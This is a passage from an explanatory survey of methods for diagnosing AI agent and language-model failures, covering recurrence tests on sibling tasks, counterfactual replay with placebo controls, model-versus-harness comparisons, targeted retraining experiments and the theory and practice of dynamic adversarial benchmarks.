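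To check the descriptions, two annotators each looked at 30 failures. They saw every failure once with the description ProbeAgent had assigned and once with a similar description from another group. They accepted 90.0% of the assigned descriptions and correctly rejected 83.3% of the alternatives. This is good evidence that the descriptions are accurate and fairly specific, but the sample included only failures for which ProbeAgent had found a matching description. The annotators also judged only whether the description fitted the trajectory, not whether correcting the mistake would have led to success.

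Most of the descriptions are based on only one failure, although the average is about two. Of the 565 groups, 361 contain a single failure. ProbeAgent found no adequate description for 29 groups. Even if all 29 were single-failure groups, 332 of the 536 descriptions would be based on one failure each. A failure mode has to recur, so most of the descriptions are of individual failures that might turn out to be failure modes.

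The tasks were also less varied than the number of environments suggests. All of them came from 14 original tasks in 10 benchmarks. In the breakdown for 16 of the configurations, five of those tasks produced about 94% of the groups.

### How many explanations recurred

Sibling tests could supply the missing support, but Huang and colleagues had the budget to start them for only 119 of 239 proposed explanations:

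| Verdict | Explanations | Share of the 119 |
|---|---|---|
| Task-specific (no recurrence) | 48 | 40.3% |
| Weak | 26 | 21.8% |
| Agent behavior | 20 | 16.8% |
| Unverified (fewer than three siblings) | 25 | 21.0% |

Among the 94 explanations with enough siblings, about half never recurred and about a fifth qualified as agent behavior. This is probably the most useful result for anyone who relies on transcripts, because all 94 had seemed plausible enough to test. Only 33 of the 565 groups include a failure mode that passed.

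A failure can be judged "task-specific" even when the original task was not unusual. The proposed explanation may be wrong, the sibling tasks may lack the real trigger, or the mistake may be rare. If an agent forgets to save in 10% of runs and attempts each of three sibling tasks three times, there is a 39% chance (0.9⁹) that it saves every time.

In the other direction, "agent behavior" is easier to reach than the two-thirds rule suggests. A sibling counts if the mistake occurs in any of its attempts, and the search normally made three. If the agent forgets to save in 30% of runs, the chance that it does so at least once in three attempts is

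1 − 0.7³ = 0.66

The chance that this happens in at least two of three siblings is then 73%, so an agent that saves its report in most runs would usually get the verdict "agent behavior". A tester should also report the share of individual runs.

Recurrence also doesn't prove that the suspected trigger is right. Suppose a tester thinks that long calculations cause the agent to fail to save. Even if the agent fails to save in three sibling tasks with long calculations, it may also fail to save after short ones. ProbeAgent's sibling tasks all keep the suspected trigger, so the tester would have to add tasks without it and compare the failure rates.

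### Changing the suspected cause and resuming the run

A more direct test is to go back to the failed run, correct the suspected mistake, and let the agent continue. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that claims about why an agent failed should rest on this kind of evidence, because a transcript can't show whether a mistake caused the failure or merely occurred alongside it.

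Ma and colleagues built DoVer to do this for teams of agents. It divides the log wherever the agents made a new plan, proposes a mistake in each part that could explain the failure, edits the plan or an instruction at that point, and lets the agents continue from there. With one agent system, DoVer turned 18% of failures into successes on one benchmark and 28% on another. It confirmed or refuted 30–60% of the proposed explanations and left the rest unresolved. A failed repair refutes an explanation only if the agents carried out the edited instruction.

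An agent may also succeed the second time by luck. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, therefore include a placebo. A diagnosing model chooses one step in a failed run and supplies one replacement action. The original agent continues from there five times. In the placebo, it continues five times after repeating its own original action. The score is

causal repair = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the placebo

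For the missing report, the diagnosing model could put a command to save the total in place of the agent's announcement that it had finished. If the agent then succeeds in four of five continuations, but also in three of five after the placebo, the score is only 20 percentage points, and most of the apparent repair would have come from giving the agent another try.

Canale and Soulis tested 13 models on 62 failures in a simulated online shop, keeping only failures that the placebo rarely repaired. The best model, Grok 4.7, scored 51.3 points, though its lead over the others was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For five of the failures, no model found a repair. Forcing a strong model to intervene at the last step reduced its score by 17.1 points, although choosing the last step works very well on some labeled datasets.

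Even a successful repair may not address the original cause. Saving the total at the last step would produce the report even if the agent had failed to save it only because of an earlier error message. This is enough to repair one run, but a developer who wants to prevent the next failure would need to know about the error message.

Resuming a run also requires restoring its exact state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states in an environment where tools fail at random, and compared the restored runs with the originals. Nine of the 24 diverged when tools failed 5% of the time, and 20 diverged when they failed 20% of the time. The saved files were identical, but they didn't include the position of the random number generator. Once the researchers restored that too, all 24 matched. The restored copies had agreed with one another even before this fix, so comparing only copies would not have exposed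 the problem. The experiment used a fixed program instead of a model, and the final grades did not change, but a model might react differently to an unexpected tool failure.

### Is it the model or the harness?

All these methods test a model and harness together. Shi and colleagues mention runs in which the harness seems to have mistaken the end of GPT-5 mini's message for the end of the task. The transcript of such a run would look as if the model had stopped on its own before writing the file.

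In the audit, GPT-5.4 left silent deliverables in 1.4% of runs with Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and in 4.9% with Terminus-2. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, switching from the developer's harness to Terminus-2 changed the rate by less than a percentage point. GPT-5.4 may work poorly with Terminus-2, or Codex may be especially good at preventing missing files. The audit can't show which explanation is right because it tested no other model in Codex.

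On average, the model seems to matter more than the harness. Across 54 benchmarks and eight models, Shi and colleagues estimated a gap of 45 points between the best and worst model and 9 points between the best and worst harness. But their models ranged from very weak to very strong, and they assumed that a harness helps or hurts every model equally. The harness can have a much larger effect on a particular model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites differences between harnesses of up to nearly 48 points for the same model on a small version of SWE-bench Verified.

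ProbeAgent's results don't separate the effects of the model and the harness very well. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on the same four original tasks in four harnesses, and only two of the six pairs of harnesses shared any group of failures. Most mistakes could therefore depend on the harness. But the low overlap could also be because ProbeAgent generated different tests in each search, or because Sonnet 5 ran out of time in 46% of runs with Terminus-2, compared with 12–13% in the other three harnesses.

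The cleanest way to separate the effects of the model and the harness is to run every model in every harness on the same tasks. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with four harnesses and up to four models on six benchmarks. On 45 SWE-bench problems, DeepSeek V4 Flash beat MiniMax M3 36% to 31% in the Codex harness, but MiniMax won 63% to 32% in OpenCode. A tester who had used only Codex might have reported a coding weakness in MiniMax that largely disappears in OpenCode.

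They also found a clear example of planning without acting. On ClawMark, a benchmark of office tasks that last several simulated days, Kimi K2.7 scored 70.4 in OpenCode and only 11.9 in a harness called Pi. In 40.5% of its attempts in Pi, the model planned an action in its reasoning but produced neither the action nor any visible text. This never happened in OpenCode. The missing actions cannot explain most of the gap between the harnesses, however, because the affected attempts scored less than 1.3 points below the other attempts in Pi.

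## Training on the failures found and testing again

A developer who can retrain the model has one more way to test a diagnosis. If the model really is weak at dates, training it on date questions should improve its answers to new ones and leave its other skills intact. But good training material often helps a little whatever its topic, so the developer also needs to know what the same amount of general training would have achieved:

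benefit of the diagnosis = gain on the weak skill from targeted training − gain on the same skill from untargeted training

If targeted training raises accuracy on new date questions from 20% to 60%, and untargeted training raises it to 45%, only 15 points of the 40-point gain support the diagnosis.

### Three training experiments

Cheng and colleagues trained six open models on about 1,000 questions from AutoDetect's searches, with GPT-4's reference answers as the text to imitate. These are some of the scores before and after training (HumanEval is the set of short programming problems):

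| Model | IFEval | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 32.3 → 42.5 | 18.9 → 25.9 | 2.5 → 4.7 | 13.4 → 18.7 |
| Mistral-7b | 51.2 → 54.3 | 42.9 → 54.8 | 4.5 → 12.6 | 32.9 → 40.9 |
| Llama3-70b | 76.9 → 79.1 | 92.2 → 92.4 | 42.3 → 46.9 | 79.3 → 81.1 |

Llama3-70b, the strongest of the six, gained only 12 of IFEval's 541 prompts and 3 of HumanEval's 164 problems.

Zeng and colleagues used far less data. GPT-4o mini wrote 128 new problems and their solutions, with each problem aimed at one weakness on EvalTree's list. Training on these raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on 1,000 held-out MATH problems from 48.7% to 52.4%. A small coding model from DeepSeek improved from 29.2% to 36.9% on 400 problems from DS-1000, a benchmark of data science tasks in Python. Both results are averages over five training runs.

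Huang and colleagues trained two models on the models' own attempts at questions, rather than on answers to imitate. Each model attempted each question eight times, GPT-5.2 compared the attempts with the reference answer, and the training made the successful ones more likely. They then tested the models on a set of questions that the untrained models had mostly failed. Accuracy rose with the size of the training set up to 150 to 200 questions, then fell slightly. They suspect that the larger sets contained too many similar failures.

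### A correct diagnosis or just good data?

EvalTree's experiment has the best controls. Zeng and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini write 128 problems from a general description of the benchmark, and 128 more from each rival method's list of weaknesses. Training on EvalTree's problems helped most. On MATH, the gain was 3.7 points, compared with about 1.5 for the problems based on the general description. GPT-4o mini wrote all the problems, so its skill at writing them can't explain the difference.

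However, the new problems were probably harder and more specific than those written from the general description, because GPT-4o mini saw five examples from the weak branch for each one. A better control would use branches chosen at random from the same tree, matched for size and for how hard other models find them. If training on problems based on those branches helped just as much, the benefit would come from using specific problems rather than from diagnosing the weakness.

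For AutoDetect, Cheng and colleagues trained Llama2-7b on questions from the three rival methods too:

| Source of the training questions | IFEval | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.3 | 18.9 | 13.4 |
| Self-Instruct | 35.7 | 21.5 | 14.6 |
| OPRO | 34.8 | 21.3 | 14.0 |
| PAIR | 37.2 | 24.6 | 15.2 |
| AutoDetect | 42.5 | 25.9 | 18.7 |

Self-Instruct does not use the target model's answers, but training on its questions still produced a third of AutoDetect's gain on IFEval. OPRO found the most failures in instruction following, but its questions helped least. The identification success rate is evidently a poor guide to how useful a method's questions are for training.

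AutoDetect's remaining advantage could come from its diagnosis or from the variety of its questions. Its questions may simply have been more relevant to IFEval, since both cover categories such as text format and word limits.

Cheng and colleagues came closer to settling whether targeting matters when they trained Llama2-7b on the questions AutoDetect had generated for GPT-3.5. The questions generated for Llama2-7b helped it clearly more. This is evidence for targeting, but GPT-3.5 is much stronger, and questions adjusted to its level may have been too hard for Llama2-7b to learn from. Mistral-7b and Llama2-70b would make a fairer pair, since they failed similar shares of their AutoDetect questions (55% and 58%). If AutoDetect identified their weaknesses correctly, each should gain more from its own questions than from the other's.

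ProbeLLM's training probably made the models more reliable on questions they could already solve occasionally, regardless of what had caused their failures. The training compares a model's eight attempts at a question with one another, so it has nothing to reinforce when all eight fail. A model with a 5% chance of answering correctly will succeed at least once in eight attempts about a third of the time (1 − 0.95⁸ = 0.34), but a model that lacks a necessary fact will fail all eight.

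Huang and colleagues don't describe a comparison with ordinary questions. A suitable control would use benchmark questions that the model answers correctly about as often as those ProbeLLM found. All variants of a question should also be in the same set, either training or test. The starting score should come from a fresh run of the model before the extra training.

### Checking the weak skills and the rest separately

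A gain in the overall score doesn't show that the training repaired the diagnosed weakness. Zeng and colleagues report their gains for whole test sets. The 3.7-point gain on the MATH test could come from an equal improvement in every skill, in which case the training helped but did not particularly help the weak skills. It could also come entirely from the weak skills. If they made up 20% of the test, accuracy on them would then have risen by nearly 19 points. EvalTree can already sort new problems into its branches, so it would be easy to check how much each skill improved.

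AutoDetect's results include a breakdown by category. Cheng and colleagues put Llama2-13b through three rounds of searching and training on instruction following, and published these failure rates:

| Category | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating a scenario | 64.4% | 32.2% |
| Using several languages | 78.9% | 58.9% |
| Word constraints | 44.4% | 25.6% |
| Including a specific sentence | 35.6% | 25.6% |
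| Text format | 65.6% | 57.8% |
| All categories | 50.2% | 43.4% |

Each of the five listed categories improved by more than the overall 6.8 points, so the unlisted categories must have improved by less on average, and some may have worsened. This would fit a targeted repair, but the five may also have been listed because they happened to change most.

Of the three experiments, ProbeLLM's has the clearest check for damage from the training. Huang and colleagues tested the trained models on a random sample of ordinary benchmark questions, and scores stayed stable. They had also mixed questions the model had answered correctly into the training data, so that it wouldn't forget them.

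Even a stable average can hide damage. It is better to compare the two versions item by item and count the items that are newly right, b, and newly wrong, c. McNemar's test uses only these:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Llama3-70b had a net gain of 12 prompts on IFEval. If it newly passed 40 prompts and newly failed 28, z is 1.46, below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level, and the developer has 28 new failures to read. If it newly passed 12 and newly failed none, z is 3.46 and the gain is convincing.

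### What fixed benchmarks are still good for

Cheng and colleagues argue that benchmarks are poor at finding one model's faults, but they measured their repairs on four static benchmarks. Zeng and colleagues used static benchmarks too. Static benchmarks are still suitable for measuring repairs because a comparison before and after training needs the same questions both times, and a search that adapts to the model can't provide them. Their questions also come from outside the search, so a gain on them is evidence that the model learned more than the style of the generated questions.

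However, IFEval has no category for simulating scenarios, so it doesn't measure the skill in which AutoDetect reported the largest improvement. All four benchmarks that Cheng and colleagues used also cover areas in which they trained the models, so the scores can't show whether the training harmed other abilities, such as translation or medical knowledge.

### Repeating the cycle

After training a model on the weaknesses found, a developer can search it for remaining ones and train it again. Llama2-13b's IFEval score rose from 34.3% to 43.3% in the first round, then to 45.4% and 47.1% in the next two. The gains shrank each round, and the last was only about nine prompts. Perhaps the first round taught the model most of what it could learn from GPT-4's answers. Training another copy on untargeted questions for the same number of rounds would show whether targeting weaknesses still helped in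 the later rounds.

Researchers had tried similar cycles with human question writers. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) introduced a website where people tried to write examples that a current model would get wrong but another person would get right. Other people checked the examples. Developers could then use them to test models and train better ones, which became the targets in the next round.

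Dynabench began with four tasks: answering questions about a passage, recognizing sentiment, detecting hate speech, and deciding whether one statement follows from another. On the last task, models that scored over 90% on two older datasets scored no more than 50% on the second and third rounds of new examples. People wrote these examples to fool models, which partly explains the low scores. Kiela and colleagues hoped for a "virtuous cycle" in which each round would lead to stronger models and harder examples.

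### Why progress can stall after three rounds

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt examined this hope mathematically in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*. Their model applies to classifiers, which choose a label for each case, and makes these assumptions:

- A perfect classifier exists.
- In each round, developers find a classifier with an error rate of at most ε on the current data.
- Annotators can find all the kinds of cases that this classifier gets wrong.
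- The next round's data is a mixture of the original data and the errors of every earlier classifier, with equal weights in the simplest version.
- At the end, the classifiers vote on each case.

Suppose ε is 1% and the original data is representative. The first classifier gets at most 1% of cases wrong. Half of the second round's data consists of those errors, so a second classifier with a 1% error rate on that data gets at most 2% of those errors wrong. Both classifiers are therefore wrong on at most 2% of 1%, or 0.02%, of all cases.

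The second classifier may get up to 2% of ordinary cases wrong, because they are only half of its data. The third learns from three equal parts and gets at most 3% of each part wrong. It therefore shares errors with the first on at most 0.03% of cases, and with the second on at most 0.06%. The vote fails only when at least two classifiers are wrong, so its error rate is at most

0.02% + 0.03% + 0.06% = 0.11%

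In general, three rounds reduce the error from about ε to a multiple of ε².

More rounds don't guarantee much more improvement because each part becomes a smaller share of the data. By the tenth round there are ten parts, and a classifier with a 1% overall error rate could get 10% of any one part wrong, including examples that earlier classifiers had learned to get right. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* proves that in some cases the error stays at or above ε²/8, however many rounds follow and however the organizers weight the data and the votes. Further rounds may help, but they aren't guaranteed to reduce the error below the order of ε².

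A hierarchical design achieves a lower error. The organizers run three rounds and combine the resulting models by vote into one classifier. They add its errors to the original data and run another three rounds, then do the same once more. A vote among the three combined classifiers gives the final prediction. The first combined classifier is wrong on about ε² of cases, and each later one repeats at most about a share ε of the earlier ones' errors, so the final error is about ε³. Ignoring constant factors, an ε of 1% leads to an error of 0.01% after the first three rounds and 0.0001% after all nine. A further level would take 27 rounds. The organizers can't run the sets of three rounds separately, because annotators might find the same errors each time.

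Wrong labels make the simple cycle worse. If 4% of cases have random binary labels, any classifier will disagree with about half of those labels, or 2% of all cases. If it makes real errors on another 1%, two thirds of the errors that annotators collect will come from the random labels, and the next classifier will train on them. AutoDetect faces a similar risk, because about 127 of every 1,000 training answers would be wrong at the error rate that its human audit found in GPT-4's reference answers.

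### Twenty rounds in practice

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran a much longer cycle of 20 rounds with real annotators. The model's task was to decide whether a statement follows from a paragraph. To keep the study affordable, they used only ten paragraphs. One group of workers wrote statements without a model, a second tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 statements per round.

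The researchers tested all the models on the same set of nearly 1,000 statements, which experts had written without trying to fool a model. After the first four rounds, the model trained on ordinary statements was the best. By round 20, the best was the model trained on the third group's statements, with 84.4% accuracy. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary statements, which implies that the latter model's accuracy was about 79%. Human accuracy was 93.2%.

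This does not contradict the theory, which shows only that progress can stall. The best model was also far from the theoretical limit. With an ε of 20%, that limit, ε²/8, is 0.5%, and the model still got 15.6% of the test wrong. Progress was leveling off by round 20, probably for another reason, such as the model's limited ability.

The results only partly support using targeted data. The third group's statements cost about twice as much each, and training on them brought no improvement on two outside datasets. When Wallace and colleagues also trained a newer model on each group's statements, its accuracy rose by 14.0 points with the ordinary statements and 16.7 with the third group's, so the untargeted data achieved about five sixths of the larger gain.

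### Comparing models that took different tests

When the search is repeated after training, the test changes along with the model, which makes progress hard to measure. Huang and colleagues report that the average failure rate in ProbeLLM's tests fell from 75% for GPT-3.5-turbo to 29% for GPT-5.2. Each model got its own questions, so the 46-point difference does not measure how much better GPT-5.2 is. Even one model's results vary between searches. GPT-4o mini failed 76% of the tests that started from MBPP in one experiment and 65% in another.

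The problem is easier to see with made-up failure rates for two versions of a model:

| | Tests written for version 1 | Tests written for version 2 | Fixed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 40% | 24% | 20% |
| Version 2 | 16% | 39% | 14% |

Version 1 failed 40% of the tests found for it and version 2 failed 39% of its own, which suggests almost no progress. Giving both versions the first set of tests exaggerates the progress, because the search chose those questions for version 1's failures. The second set is likewise biased against version 2. The fixed set favors neither version, and the failure rate on it fell from 20% to 14%.

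Developers should keep a fixed test set alongside the adaptive tests, as Wallace and colleagues did with their expert-written statements. The set should contain general items, to reveal any damage from the training, and new items for each diagnosed weakness, written before the training starts. Developers should keep the set private and never use its failures to choose training data, since the set would then become part of the search for weaknesses. They can use the adaptive tests to look for weaknesses that the fixed set misses.

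Eventually the fixed set will become too easy or too narrow. Before replacing it, the developer should run several versions of the model on both the old set and the new one. If the same version scores 86% on the old set and 71% on the new one, the 15-point drop is due to the change of set rather than a decline in the model.
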